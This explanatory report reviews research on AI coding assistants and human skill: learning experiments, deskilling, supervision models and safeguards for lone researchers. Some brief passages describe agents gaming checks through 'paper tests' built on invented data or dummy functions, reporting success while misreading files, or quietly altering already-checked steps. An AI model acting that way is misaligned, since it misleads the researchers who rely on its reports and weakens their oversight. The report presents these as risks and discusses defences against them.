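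All participants had up to 35 minutes to write a timer that ran alongside other functions, and a function that retrieved records and handled missing ones. They then took a 27-point quiz, without AI, on understanding Trio's concepts, reading code that used it and finding errors in that code.

People who had used AI scored 4.15 points lower on average. Shen and Tamkin give this as 17%, although 4.15 points is about 15% of 27. The gap was 0.738 standard deviations (Cohen's *d*), so if scores follow a bell curve, the average AI user did worse than about 77% of the people without AI. If AI made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur by chance in about 1 in 100 experiments (*p* = 0.010).

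AI users were slightly faster on average, but not significantly. Some spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. AI did help people finish, since all 26 AI users completed both tasks, while four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time.

The gap in scores was largest on the debugging questions. Shen and Tamkin think this is because people without AI made more errors (a median of three, compared with one for people with AI) and had to fix them alone. Some of those errors came from misunderstanding how Trio works, so fixing them taught people some of what the quiz tested.

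Shen and Tamkin also watched the screen recordings and sorted 24 of the AI users into six patterns.

| How they used the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
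| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Began with a question or two, then handed over all the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Had it repeatedly find faults or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 min |

The two highest scorers let AI write their code, as did the people who delegated everything, but they then asked about what it had written. People who typed out the AI's code by hand scored about the same as those who pasted it. People seem to learn by working out why the code does what it does, which copying doesn't require.

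### How far the result reaches

Participants were not assigned to these six patterns. Curious or able people may be more likely to ask for explanations, and might have learned more under any conditions. The 12 people in the three better patterns averaged 69%, about the same as people without AI, but that compares the more successful half of one group with the whole of the other. The patterns give a reason to try asking for explanations, but they don't prove that it works. These limitations don't weaken the main finding that access to the assistant lowered average scores, because access was assigned at random.

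The experiment was also very short. People build programming skill over months or years, and a developer who used Trio every week might soon catch up, or might keep delegating the work and fall further behind. Participants in both groups received a flat $150 and instructions to finish quickly, so they had little reason to learn a library they might never use again. The group without AI still learned more, because they couldn't finish any other way. The result therefore still applies to people who just want to get a task done, as many do at work.

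Shen and Tamkin's chat assistant ran on GPT-4o, and the lack of a significant time saving is out of date because a current agent could do both tasks in minutes. The loss of learning is less likely to be out of date, because an agent leaves the person with less to work out. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to reduce learning more than their chat assistant did, and Balepur and colleagues found that agent users understood their own code less well than chatbot users did. A newer model may still teach better than GPT-4o did if someone asks it to explain.

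What people know straight after a task can differ from what they remember later. Bergh, Vassar and colleagues (2026) tested both in *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*. They gave 55 computing students three short programming tasks, with either ChatGPT or an ordinary web search. The students with ChatGPT wrote better code, scoring 89% compared with 69%, but did worse on questions about the tasks. They scored 41% immediately afterwards and 39% two days later, while the web search group scored 53% and 52%.

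The gap therefore lasted at least two days. However, some questions were about details of the students' own solutions, so they tested memory of those tasks as well as general programming knowledge. Bergh and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which AI had no significant effect on what Python beginners retained, either immediately or a week later.

### What other experiments add

Fan sorts studies by what the researchers assigned at random, because that determines which effects they can attribute to AI. Several trials gave randomly chosen people access to AI, with conflicting results. In trials with 1,222 people in total, Liu and colleagues found that AI lowered later unaided performance by about 0.42 standard deviations. Contractor and Reyes gave some of their 211 students an AI assistant and found that it raised unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the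 gain lasted a week. Both results are sound causal evidence, so AI can help or harm learning depending on the circumstances.

A trial by Bastani and colleagues provides the best evidence on which circumstances matter, because it also randomized the kind of help students got. About 1,000 high school students practiced math with an ordinary GPT-4 tutor, with a version that gave hints instead of solutions, or without AI. The ordinary tutor raised practice scores by 48%, but on a later exam taken without AI, the students who had used it scored 17% lower than those who had practiced without AI. The hint-giving tutor raised practice scores by 127%, with no detectable loss on the exam. Because the tutors were assigned at random, stronger students couldn't choose the better one, whereas such self-selection is the main weakness of Shen and Tamkin's six patterns. Programmers may not respond as these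 students did.

But students can also get too little direct help. In another trial in Fan's review, Alsaiari and colleagues gave 329 students different kinds of AI feedback. The odds of revising their work were nearly three times as high for students who received direct suggestions as for those who received only prompts to reflect, and a mix of the two worked best. Beginners often didn't know what to do with the prompts.

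Fan found these studies by following citations and running targeted searches, so the review isn't evidence of how common each result is. Only three of the trials in the review randomized the form of AI help.

Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, tested people on logic puzzles before, during and after a period when some could get help. Each puzzle involved putting six objects in order using five clues. The researchers randomly assigned the 124 participants to three groups for the 20-minute middle period. One group had no help. The other two could ask a simulated AI to reveal one object's correct position at a time, losing 0.1 points per request in one group and 0.18 in the other.

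All three groups improved, placing 1.95 more objects correctly per minute without help, 1.66 more with expensive help and 1.32 more with cheap help. The difference between cheap help and none passed only a lenient statistical test (one-sided *p* < 0.10), so it could easily be chance. In the final period, people who had been offered cheap help were as accurate as the others but took 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for those who had no help (*p* = 0.01). These results are weak causal evidence that easily available help slows learning. About 40% of those offered help never asked for any, which may have hidden a larger effect.

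Participants who worked longer on each puzzle before asking for help improved more, while the number of requests made no difference. This result resembles the patterns Shen and Tamkin found and has the same limitation, since people chose when to ask. The experiment also shows that assisted work is a poor guide to skill. When the researchers used performance in the middle period to predict performance in the last, they overestimated people who had used AI and underestimated those who hadn't.

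### Competitive programmers

In *When the Scaffold Stays On*, Yao (2026) followed a much larger group for much longer, but without an experiment. The data cover 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. Yao couldn't see who used AI, so he or she inferred AI use from how people practiced, expecting those who rely on AI to solve more problems at the first attempt, make fewer attempts per problem, and retry less often in the minutes after a failure.

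Yao compared users who had reached either of two elite international contests that ban AI with users who hadn't. Among those who hadn't, users whose practice fitted the AI pattern one standard deviation more closely gained about 18 fewer rating points (about 6% of the average gain) after ChatGPT's release. Among those who had, there was no clear link. Among people who took up competitive programming after AI coding tools appeared and went on to the elite university contest, those whose practice had shifted further toward the AI pattern were on teams that solved slightly *more* problems there.

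Yao suggests that some people use AI instead of practicing while others use it to practice better, and that qualifying rounds without AI eliminate the first group. This fits the results, but the study can't confirm it or show that AI slowed anyone's progress. The change in practice didn't coincide with the release of GitHub Copilot or ChatGPT, and it was largest on the problems that AI handled worst. People may also have practiced differently for reasons unrelated to AI. Even if Yao is right, slower improvement is a failure to acquire skill rather than deskilling.

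### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automation can gradually erode the skills people need to supervise it, because it removes the practice that maintains those skills. Bainbridge was writing mainly about industrial plants, where an operator who has watched a machine for years may have become inexperienced again by the time it fails. The operator then needs more skill than normal, because something unusual has probably gone wrong.

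Bainbridge also saw that the problem could stay hidden for years, because former manual operators supervised the automated plants of the time, using skills that later generations couldn't be expected to have. Many developers who now review agents' code also learned to program before agents existed. Even if they keep their skills, a company may not notice the problem until they retire. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) applies the argument to people who use agents from the start and may never develop the basic skills needed to intervene.

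Supervision surely takes skill, but it may not take the *same* skill as doing the work. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (Vella and Blincoe, 2026) describes "supervisory engineering work" as directing AI, evaluating its output and correcting its mistakes. Someone could be good at this without remembering the exact syntax of a loop. Shen and Tamkin left code-writing questions out of their quiz partly because a web search or an AI query can easily correct a syntax error.

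*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) usefully distinguishes knowing what you want from being able to check whether you got it. The hydrologist will still know that water levels matter when an agent writes the scripts. But working out why a script has moved some readings by an hour takes debugging skill, which is where Shen and Tamkin's AI users did worst. The reply that supervision needs different skills therefore holds for syntax but not for debugging. People might learn to debug by reviewing agents' code instead of writing their own, but these experiments didn't test that.

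Bainbridge thought that skill takes practice because people recall knowledge more easily if they use it often, and because they develop a working knowledge of a system only by acting on it and seeing what happens. Research from other professions mostly supports this. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) cites a study of 126 airline pilots in which recent flight practice predicted how well they flew a manual approach better than their total experience did. It also cites research showing that unused mental skills fade faster than physical ones, a concern for programmers, whose work is mostly mental.

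The closest example of deskilling with AI comes from medicine. After several medical centers introduced AI to help doctors find growths during colonoscopies, doctors found growths in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they did without it, down from 28.4% before. The study was observational, so changes in the patients or in the doctors' effort could explain some of the drop.

The claim that automation removes practice is the weakest part of the argument, because how much people practice depends on how they use AI. In Vella and Blincoe's survey, 82% of developers said they spent less time writing code. But seven of Shen and Tamkin's AI users asked only about concepts and fixed their errors themselves, so they still practiced. AI can also provide extra practice. Yao cites research finding that training with chess computers raised players' ratings, because the computer replaced the opponent and left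 the player to do the thinking.

Organizations can also restore the practice that automation removes. Bainbridge suggested that operators take manual control for a short time in each shift, or train on simulators. In the United States, reactor operators must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts per quarter to keep an active license. Airline pilots must have made three takeoffs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the past 90 days. Such rules make sense only if skills fade without practice but can be maintained despite automation.

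### Does better AI need less supervision?

Bainbridge's argument matters less if AI agents rarely fail. If their mistakes became so rare that most checks weren't worth the effort, keeping the skill to do them might not be worth it either.

Gan and Gan model mathematically how a sensible organization would respond as its tools improved. In the model, people check work alongside an automated checker that sometimes stops working, and the organization pays for them to stay in practice. A better checker leaves fewer errors for people to catch, so practice becomes less worthwhile. In one example, the organization with the best checker gives up routine practice completely.

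| Automated checker | Errors caught while it works | Errors caught when it first fails |
|---|---|---|
| Least informative | 86.8% | 75.0% |
| Most informative | 99.3% | 21.5% |

These figures come from the model's assumptions, not a real workplace. They partly support the reply that better AI needs less supervision. Even if people never regained skill during a failure, the better checker would catch more errors overall unless it was unavailable more than about 19% of the time. A better tool can therefore be worth using even if people lose skill.

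Relying on an agent isn't worth the loss of skill when errors during a failure do much more harm than other errors, or when work can't wait. A pilot, for example, can't postpone a landing, but the river group can postpone an import if its agent is unavailable. The group's greater danger is a failure that nobody notices, such as an agent that misreads files from a new kind of sensor but reports success, because nobody would know to postpone the import.

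An organization also can't rebuild lost skill immediately. Gan and Gan give an example in which people lose 10% of their skill each period and new training takes four periods to take effect. Their skill declines three times before the training helps, so they need to start with 1 ÷ 0.9³ = 1.372 times the required level. If finding faults in the import script requires a score of 60 on some test, the developer needs a score of about 82 when practice stops.

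With better AI, people therefore have to step in less often, but they may need just as much skill when they do. If agents handle all the easy faults, the ones left for people will be harder than average. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get so little practice at work.

### Experienced developers over months

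There is little evidence on whether experienced developers lose skill after months of using AI. Shen and Tamkin's participants included many experienced programmers, and those without AI scored higher at every level of experience. But none of the participants knew Trio beforehand, so the experiment could show only that those using AI learned less about it, not that they lost skills they already had.

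Longer studies of professionals have mostly not measured what they can do without AI. Vella and Blincoe surveyed the same 95 software engineers in October 2024 and April 2025 and reported how the engineers thought their time, productivity and experience of work had changed. *Evolving with AI* (Sergeyuk, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analyzed two years of records from 800 developers' programming tools. AI users wrote much more code and also deleted much more, which shows a change in how they work but doesn't measure their unaided ability.

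Yao describes two studies of other professions that give some reason for optimism. In a three-month experiment with patent lawyers, senior lawyers who had used AI later did better without it than colleagues who hadn't used it. Junior lawyers showed no average gain, and their results were more often either good or poor. At a call center, workers who had used an AI assistant handled chats faster during its outages than they had before they got it. Experienced developers may also learn from AI, but the lawyers and call center workers weren't handing whole tasks to an agent for hours at a time.

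To find out, researchers would have to test how well developers code without AI at the start and again months later, and compare them with similar developers who had kept writing code themselves. That comparison is becoming harder to arrange. Many developers in METR's second productivity experiment avoided tasks they would have to do without AI. In two of Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies, between a quarter and a third of the people told not to use AI used it anyway.

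## How the risks change when one researcher works alone

The river group has a hydrologist who knows the data, a developer who knows the code, and colleagues who read their pull requests. Many research projects have only one person. A doctoral student might install the sensors, write the import script, analyze the readings and write the paper, with a coding agent but no colleague who reads the code. Chan (2026) argues in *SHAPR* that working alone magnifies over-reliance and the loss of situation awareness and learning.

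SHAPR is a set of working practices for people who write *research software* (software for carrying out scholarly inquiry) alone with AI. Chan claims in one sentence that working alone magnifies the risks of using AI. Chan's reason is that solo researchers have to decide by themselves how to interpret, check and use what AI produces. Chan offers no data for this and describes the paper as conceptual.

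### The source behind the claim

Chan cites *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction* (Amershi, Weld and colleagues, 2019) for the three risks themselves, but the paper neither states nor tests any of them. It proposes 18 rules for designing products that contain AI. The researchers asked 49 design practitioners to find places where 20 popular products, such as music recommenders and navigation apps, followed or broke these rules.

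Two of the rules relate closely to Chan's risks. One is to help users understand how often the system may make mistakes, which might limit over-reliance. The other is to let users find out why the system did what it did, which might help them keep track of it. But the practitioners judged only the products' design, and nobody measured how far users relied on the products, what they understood or what they learned.

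Experiments provide better evidence for all three risks. Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw, Endsley and Kiris's participants understood less of their journey under full automation, and Shen and Tamkin's AI users learned less about a new library. These experiments tested individuals, so their results are relevant to lone researchers. But they can't show that colleagues would have reduced the harm, which the claim that solo work magnifies the risks assumes.

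*Automation Bias and Errors: Are Crews Better Than Individuals?* (2000), by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and colleagues, compared individuals with two-person crews on simulated flight tasks, using an automated aid that sometimes failed. Crews were as likely as individuals to miss problems that the aid hadn't flagged, and to follow its advice when other information contradicted it. A code reviewer differs from a second crew member, because the reviewer usually comes to the work later and may know things the code's author doesn't. Still, the result is a good reason not to assume that a second person helps.

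### What a team can supply

Chan's one sentence omits most of the argument, but the rest of the paper suggests how it would go. A team can provide several protections that the student lacks.

| What a team can supply | Risk it limits | What the student has instead |
|---|---|---|
| A second reader for each change | Over-reliance | Another look at the code, or an AI reviewer |
| Different people to design, build and evaluate | Over-reliance | One person in every role |
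| Colleagues who remember why the code is as it is | Loss of understanding | Notes, old chats and memory |
| Colleagues to learn from | Failure to build skill | The AI's explanations, if the student asks for them |

Chan calls the second row's problem *role multiplexing*, meaning that one person fills several roles that a team would divide. The student frames the research problem, designs the software, writes it, evaluates it and reflects on what the work has shown. Evaluation suffers most, because the evaluator has the same assumptions as the designer. A student who didn't think of the older sensor's −99 readings when planning the import fix probably won't think of them an hour later when testing it.

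Chan (2026), in *Applying SHAPR in AI-Assisted Research Software Development*, warns that people without collaborators can lose track of why they made a design choice or how AI influenced it. When Chan built a share trading system alone with ChatGPT, names in the code became inconsistent, and development became more fragile when the project notes were unclear or out of date. Teams have these problems too, and no team built the same system for comparison. Still, the example suggests that a chat assistant won't keep track of a project's details unless somebody keeps good notes for it.

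The argument about learning is less clear-cut. A colleague who reviews the student's code might explain why it is wrong and so teach the student something they hadn't known to ask about. But having colleagues doesn't guarantee this. The professionals whom Ribeiro and colleagues interviewed worked in companies with many experienced people, yet they increasingly took their questions to AI first.

### How much a second check is worth

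A second reader helps only by finding faults that the first one missed. Suppose the student's code has 100 faults over the life of the project, and a careful check finds 60% of them. The student finds 60 and misses 40. If a colleague then checks the code, and is equally likely to find a fault whether or not the student found it, the colleague finds 24 of the remaining 40, leaving 16.

An AI reviewer could find as many faults as the colleague and still help much less. Suppose it also finds 60 of the 100 faults, but the student had already found 48 of them. The other 12 are only 30% of those the student missed, so 28 faults remain undetected.

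For two checks that each miss a share *q* of the faults, the share that both miss is

q² + ρ × q × (1 − q)

Here ρ is the correlation between the checks. It is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always miss the same faults. It is negative if each check tends to find what the other misses. With q = 0.4, the formula gives these results:

| Second check | ρ | Faults left out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
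| None | | 40 |
| Reviewer with the same blind spots as the student | 1 | 40 |
| AI reviewer with similar blind spots | 0.5 | 28 |
| Independent colleague | 0 | 16 |
| Colleague whose strengths complement the student's | −0.25 | 10 |

These values are only illustrations, but there are reasons to expect an AI reviewer to miss some of the same problems as the student. The AI often depends on what the student tells it. If the student forgets to mention the older sensor, the reviewer may not consider it either, although an agent that searches the raw files could find the −99s. There is also some weak evidence from code review. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) reports that related code changes followed more often when people reviewed human-written code than when AI agents were involved. However, a code change doesn't always mean that a reviewer caught a fault.

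Colleagues share blind spots too. Two students of the same supervisor may have learned the same wrong way to handle missing readings. The best second reader for the import script is someone whose knowledge differs from the author's, so a hydrologist and a developer make a good pair even if neither is an outstanding reviewer.

A lone researcher can also add a second check without a second person. Suppose the student and the AI reviewer have missed 28 faults, and the student then finds 60% of them by working out some results by hand and comparing them with the program's output. About 11 faults remain, fewer than with the independent colleague. This works only if the hand calculation doesn't repeat the mistake in the code.

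### When nobody knows the right answer

Research software is harder to check independently than most other software. The developer of an online shop knows that two $10 items should cost $20, and customers will complain if the total is too high. But a student measures a river's temperature and level because nobody knows what they have been, so there are no known values to check the results against. The student would notice an average of −42 degrees, but could mistake a trend that is slightly too steep for a real finding.

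*How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty, 2026) points out that scientists often write code to explore data or simulate something they can't observe directly, so they don't know what a correct result should look like. People may also stop looking for faults once the result matches their hypothesis. A colleague who expected something different would have a reason to keep looking.

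One retraction they attribute to a coding error is that of a 2015 paper by Amelia Karraker and Kenzie Latham on illness and divorce. Karraker and Latham reported that older couples were more likely to divorce if the wife became seriously ill, but not if the husband did. The result was plausible enough to publish, but their code had counted people who dropped out of the study as divorced. When they corrected it, the result held only for wives with heart problems. As in the import script, the code had treated missing information as a real observation.

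The paper had two authors and had passed peer review. The error came to light after researchers at another university tried to reproduce the analysis and couldn't match the number of divorces. This case supports independent checking more than working in teams, because a lone researcher could have made the same mistake and the same outsiders could have found it.

### How scientists check AI-written code

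O'Brien and colleagues also provide some of the best evidence on how scientists check code from AI. In summer 2025, they asked researchers who program to describe one recent task they had used AI for and how they decided whether the result was acceptable. They received 527 accounts, 506 of which were clear enough to classify. Many accounts mentioned more than one check.

| Check | Share of accounts |
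|---|---|
| Ran the code | 52.8% |
| Inspected the output | 22.5% |
| Read the code | 19.4% |
| Looked at a plot or other visual output | 16.2% |
| Compared the result with a known or earlier one | 7.5% |
| Used automated tests | 2.8% |
| Had another person check it | 2.0% |
| Compared it with another AI tool's answer | 0.4% |

Running code shows that it doesn't crash, but wouldn't reveal that the water levels had been deleted. O'Brien and colleagues describe most of these episodes as a closed loop between one person and one AI tool. A hand calculation, an older version of the program or another person's review provides evidence from outside that loop, unlike running the code or asking the same AI to explain it.

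The low figures for tests and review may understate how often scientists use them, because respondents described a single task and may have left out some checks. When asked about their work in general, about a third of the same respondents said they regularly used code review. Some tasks, such as changing the colors in a chart, also need little checking.

Respondents' confidence that they could evaluate the AI's output was not reliably related to the checks they described. It was more closely related to their confidence in the tool (a correlation of 0.33) and in their own ability to do the task alone (0.30). Respondents with less than about four years of programming experience tended to trust the tool more than themselves. This is worrying for a doctoral student who has no one to question that confidence, though the survey can't show whose code was wrong.

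The accounts came from a larger survey of 868 scientists who program, which O'Brien, Parker and colleagues (2025) describe in full in *A survey of generative AI adoption and perceived productivity among scientists*. AI users rated nine statements about how the tool affected their work, such as whether they finished tasks faster, and their average rating became a score for perceived productivity. The best single predictor of that score was how many lines of AI-written code a person usually accepted at once, with a correlation of 0.31, or about 9.6% of the variation. Leaving out the one statement about producing more lines of code lowered the correlation only to 0.28.

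Scientists who made less use of practices such as testing, code review and version control also felt slightly more productive with AI. Those with less programming experience did too, but mainly if they made little use of these practices. One explanation is that people who rarely check their code miss its faults. Another is that AI does help beginners most. The survey didn't measure code quality, so it can't show which explanation is right. People who accept a hundred lines at once may also revise them heavily afterwards.

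Both studies describe chat assistants more than agents. Only 17 of the 609 AI users who named a main tool chose Claude Code or Cursor. An agent can run its own code and write its own tests, so scientists who use one may now leave these steps to it and judge only the results.

### Researchers who are alone within a group

Neither study compares people who work alone with people who work in teams. Nearly all the respondents worked at universities, and many must have had colleagues nearby, yet hardly any mentioned asking one to check the AI's code. If that is typical, many research groups have colleagues who could check the code but seldom ask them to. The student has no such colleagues, but working alone would then add less risk than Chan's argument implies.

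Colleagues can still affect how a researcher writes code. One respondent, the only person in their research group who used the statistics program SAS, wrote an analysis in another language, R, so the rest of the group could reproduce it. They knew R less well and turned to AI for help. Using R made the work easier for others to check, but it also gave the respondent a reason to rely on AI for code they were less able to judge.

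Publishing code doesn't ensure that anyone will examine it either, so the student can't count on strangers to find the missing water levels. In the full survey, 47% of scientists said they published the code behind their work always or most of the time, but only 9.5% said that people outside their group reused it that often.

### What would test the claim

To find out whether solo work magnifies the risks of AI, researchers would need to compare four conditions: one person without AI, one person with AI, a team without AI and a team with AI. Comparing only the two conditions with AI wouldn't be enough, because teams may make fewer mistakes than individuals whether or not they use AI.

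The result would also depend on what "magnified" means. Suppose a project has 10 faults when people write the code and 20 when AI writes it, perhaps because AI produces more code. With the detection rates used earlier, these faults would remain after checking:

| | Without AI | With AI | Added by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| Two people with independent checks | 1.6 | 3.2 | 1.6 |

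AI adds more faults to a lone researcher's work than to a pair's, but it doubles the number of remaining faults in both cases. Working alone therefore magnifies the risk in absolute terms but not in relative terms. The absolute increase matters more to someone who has to correct the published record, while comparing the relative increases would show whether AI itself affects people differently when they work alone.

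A fair experiment would assign people to the four conditions at random. Otherwise, differences in the results could come from the kinds of people and projects that end up in teams. The experimenters would need to plant faults in analyses whose correct results the participants didn't know. Two people have twice as many working hours as one, so the experiment should either give teams and individuals the same total hours or report the team's extra hours.

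Counting faults would measure only over-reliance. To measure understanding, the experimenters could ask participants weeks later to explain or change the code. To measure learning, they would have to test each person without AI, since a team can do well while one member learns nothing. All this would be expensive, which may be why Chan's claim still rests on argument.

### The case for working alone

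Solo work may also reduce some risks, partly because responsibility isn't divided. In a team, the author may check the code less because a reviewer will look at it, and the reviewer may check it less because the author presumably tested it. A researcher working alone knows that no colleague will catch a mistake.

This effect would have to be large to cancel the benefit of a second reader. In the earlier example, one careful person finds 60 of 100 faults and leaves 40. Two independent readers would leave more than 40 only if each became careless enough to find less than about 37% (1 − √0.4). If each found 40%, they would leave 36 faults, slightly fewer than the careful person, but together they would do twice the reading. A lone researcher can also relax because an AI reviewer will look at the code, which removes the advantage of undivided responsibility.

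A second advantage is that one person can hold a coherent picture of the whole project. Chan also notes that solo work closely connects knowledge of the subject with the design of the software. In the river group, the hydrologist and the developer each have part of that picture. The student has all of it and doesn't have to explain it to anyone, which avoids the misunderstandings that might arise between any of the six pairs of people in a group of four.

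Working alone seems likely to protect a student's understanding of the software when the student does much of the design. But if an agent makes most of the decisions, the student may never develop that understanding, and there is no one else who might.

*One Developer Is All You Need* (Vilas Boas, Pinto and colleagues, 2026) describes a successful project by one engineer at the Brazilian bank Itaú Unibanco. In August and September 2025, the engineer used four AI agents to do a job planned for four people, finishing in nine weeks instead of the planned 18 and using an eighth of the planned staff time. The engineer accepted 90% of the AI-written code without structural changes. Final validation found one defect, and the researchers recorded none after release.

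The engineer had more than eight years of experience, four of them with the bank's own systems. Vilas Boas and colleagues say that this knowledge supplied the quality control that teammates would otherwise have provided. Many doctoral students couldn't provide that quality control themselves. The engineer also had help from an accessibility specialist, who signed off each feature, and a human reviewer, who tested the software before release. The study covers one project, the engineer collected its data, and no four-person team did the same job for comparison. It shows that one expert with AI can do a team's development work, but it doesn't show that the expert can do so without other people's checks.

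The last argument for solo work with AI is that the student may have had no help before. Someone who could never find a colleague to explain an error message can now ask an AI at any hour. One respondent in O'Brien and colleagues' study was reviewing a paper and suspected a mistake in its roughly 2,000 lines of code. They thought finding it by hand would be hopeless and would probably have given up without AI, but ChatGPT located it at once. They knew from the paper what was wrong, which made the mistake easier to find than one nobody suspected.

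For someone in that position, the relevant comparison is with working alone without AI. In the earlier example, an AI reviewer reduces the share of faults that get through from 40% to 28%. If the student also lets AI write the code, and that code has more faults than their own, some of the benefit is lost. The published work would still have fewer faults unless the AI's code started with at least 43% more than the student's (0.40 ÷ 0.28 = 1.43).

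## Safeguards for a researcher working alone

Suppose the doctoral student who measures the river also runs an online survey asking people who live along it whether they would leave home after a flood warning. Some people submit the form twice, so the student has an agent write a *pipeline*, a series of scripts that run in order, to remove duplicate records and count the answers. No colleague will read the code, and if the pipeline removes the wrong records, it will still produce a believable percentage.

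SHAPR, Chan's set of practices for researchers working alone, is better at keeping records and responsibilities clear than at finding faults, so the student also needs ideas from other sources.

### How SHAPR works

Chan based SHAPR on Action Design Research, a method that Sein and colleagues set out in 2011 for learning about a problem by building something and putting it to use. Each cycle consists of building, intervention (using the thing in its intended setting) and evaluation. In one cycle, the student might write the pipeline, run it on the first week's answers and examine what it removed. The results may change the research question as well as the code. But the method is meant for an organization with several people in different roles, and it includes little advice on day-to-day programming. Chan wrote SHAPR to provide that advice for one person working with AI.

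Under SHAPR, the student takes on five roles and makes a point of noticing which one they are in. The AI can help with tasks within a role but never holds the role itself. In the survey project, the work might divide like this:

| Role | What the student decides | How AI may help |
|---|---|---|
| Research problem framer | Whether the study is about people or households | Suggests other ways to frame the question |
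| System designer | Which records count as duplicates | Suggests possible designs |
| Developer | Which code to keep, change or discard | Drafts the code |
| Evaluator | Whether the cleaned data are good enough to analyze | Summarizes test results and points out oddities |
| Reflective analyst | What the project has taught that others could use | Finds patterns in the notes |

The student also keeps full responsibility for research integrity, ethics and reporting. On the five-level autonomy scale, this limits AI to L2 for design and L3 for code.

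SHAPR treats the history of the software as research evidence. The student keeps the code and its earlier versions, settings, prompts, plans, design notes, test results and written reflections, and links each note to the version of the code it explains. In a March 2026 follow-up paper, Chan adds that a conversation with AI becomes research evidence only when it leads to a change in the software and the researcher documents it. This rule keeps the record short, but the record could omit the reasons for rejecting an idea, because a rejected idea doesn't change the code.

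The last element is a set of *checkpoints*, within and between cycles, at which the student reviews what has changed, how AI influenced it, and whether the work still serves the research question. Nobody else has to approve anything, so a student in a hurry can pass a checkpoint without properly reviewing the work.

### What SHAPR leaves open

Chan's original paper, from February 2026, doesn't test SHAPR on a project. In April, Chan reported using it to build the share trading system with ChatGPT. Chan credits several habits with keeping the project coherent. One was writing "contracts" that fixed the names, data structures and rules the AI's code had to follow. Another was saving a snapshot of the code and notes at the end of each cycle, so that the next could start from a known state. Chan also jotted down notes while coding and had ChatGPT tidy them later.

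The paper offers useful practical advice but weak evidence that SHAPR works. The framework's creator was also its user, there was no similar project without SHAPR for comparison, and the paper doesn't count the faults that these habits prevented or caught.

The February paper also excludes software that AI writes with minimal human involvement, which limits its use now that so many people work with agents. In March, Chan relaxed this exclusion to include agents that coordinate parts of a cycle while a human supervises and validates their work. The student still has to decide what the agent may do without approval. It makes sense to limit the agent's access and keep a backup it can't reach, as a team would.

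The March paper also gives the student's academic supervisor a bigger role. When agents do much of the development, the supervisor should ensure the research is rigorous, and the student should be able to explain and justify how the software was developed. Many "solo" researchers therefore have someone they can ask, at least occasionally.

### Can one person separate roles by naming them?

Naming a role probably does some good, because a student who has to spend time as "evaluator" may at least remember to evaluate. That reminder may be useful, since few of the scientists in O'Brien and colleagues' study mentioned automated tests or another person's review. But taking on a role doesn't give the student knowledge they lack, such as the fact that couples might share an email address. Chan gives no evidence that naming roles helps people find more faults.

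Time between writing and checking may help more. In *Measuring the Crowd Within* (2008), Edward Vul and Harold Pashler had people guess the answers to factual questions, such as what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States, and then guess again. The average of a person's two guesses was more accurate than either guess alone. An immediate second guess improved accuracy about a tenth as much as another person's guess would have, and a second guess three weeks later improved it about a third as much. Guessing facts is very different from checking code, but the result suggests that waiting can make people slightly more independent of their earlier judgments, and that a second person still helps much more than a three-week wait.

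Writing tests before the code also separates the roles, because the student decides what the right output is before a plausible but wrong solution from the agent can influence that decision. The student's blind spots remain, so it is worth asking another person about the few decisions a test can't settle, such as what makes two survey records duplicates.

### What other guidance adds

Bridgeford, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Ten Simple Rules for AI-Assisted Coding in Science*, agree with Chan that a researcher should frame the problem and take responsibility for the result, but they give more specific advice about programming. They advise researchers to learn what their data look like, including any patterns in what is missing, before asking for code. Researchers should also be fluent in at least one programming language, describe the tests they want before the AI writes anything,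 and save working code before an agent changes it. When they find a bug, they should add a test that would catch it if it came back.

They also warn about "paper tests", which pass because the AI has inserted invented data or dummy functions. The student can guard against these by writing the expected answers personally and keeping them where the agent can't edit them.

These rules come from the researchers' experience, not from experiments. Bridgeford and colleagues admit that even people who follow them rarely get through a project without problems. Some of their advice, such as the warning that AI needs human guidance to frame a problem, also reflects the tools of 2025. Agents have improved since then, but the student still has to tell even a very capable one whether the study is about people or households.

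Barnes (2026), in *Integrating AI Coding Agents Into Scientific Research*, warns that an agent can quietly change an early step of an analysis after the researcher has checked it. If the student's agent edits the script that removes duplicates, a chart made last week is out of date, with no sign of it on the chart. Rerunning the whole pipeline before reporting any result would solve the problem.

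Barnes also recommends breaking code on purpose to see whether the tests fail, a technique usually called *mutation testing*. For example, the researcher changes a "less than" sign to "greater than" and reruns the tests. If they still pass, they are probably too weak, although some changes make no difference to the output. Mutation testing is especially useful when the same agent wrote both the code and the tests.

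Barnes proposes a six-level scale, the PROOF Ladder, for readers of the finished research. At the bottom level, a person has verified the results and the files are under version control. At the top level, the researcher has published the files, their history and the prompts, an independent agent has regenerated the analysis, and several independent researchers have confirmed that they could regenerate it too. Barnes says the scale measures how well researchers controlled AI's part in the work, not whether the results are true. A pipeline that wrongly merges couples could reach the top level if everyone who reran it used the same rule.

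### What research-software journals require

Some journals and volunteer groups review research software itself, which could give the student the outside reader they lack. But the reviewers expect authors to check AI-written code before submitting it.

The Journal of Open Source Software (JOSS) allows AI-generated code if authors disclose which tools and versions they used, where, and for what. Authors must also affirm that people reviewed and validated everything the AI produced and made the main design decisions. An incomplete or inaccurate disclosure counts as an ethical violation, and the journal may reject the paper or inform the authors' institutions.

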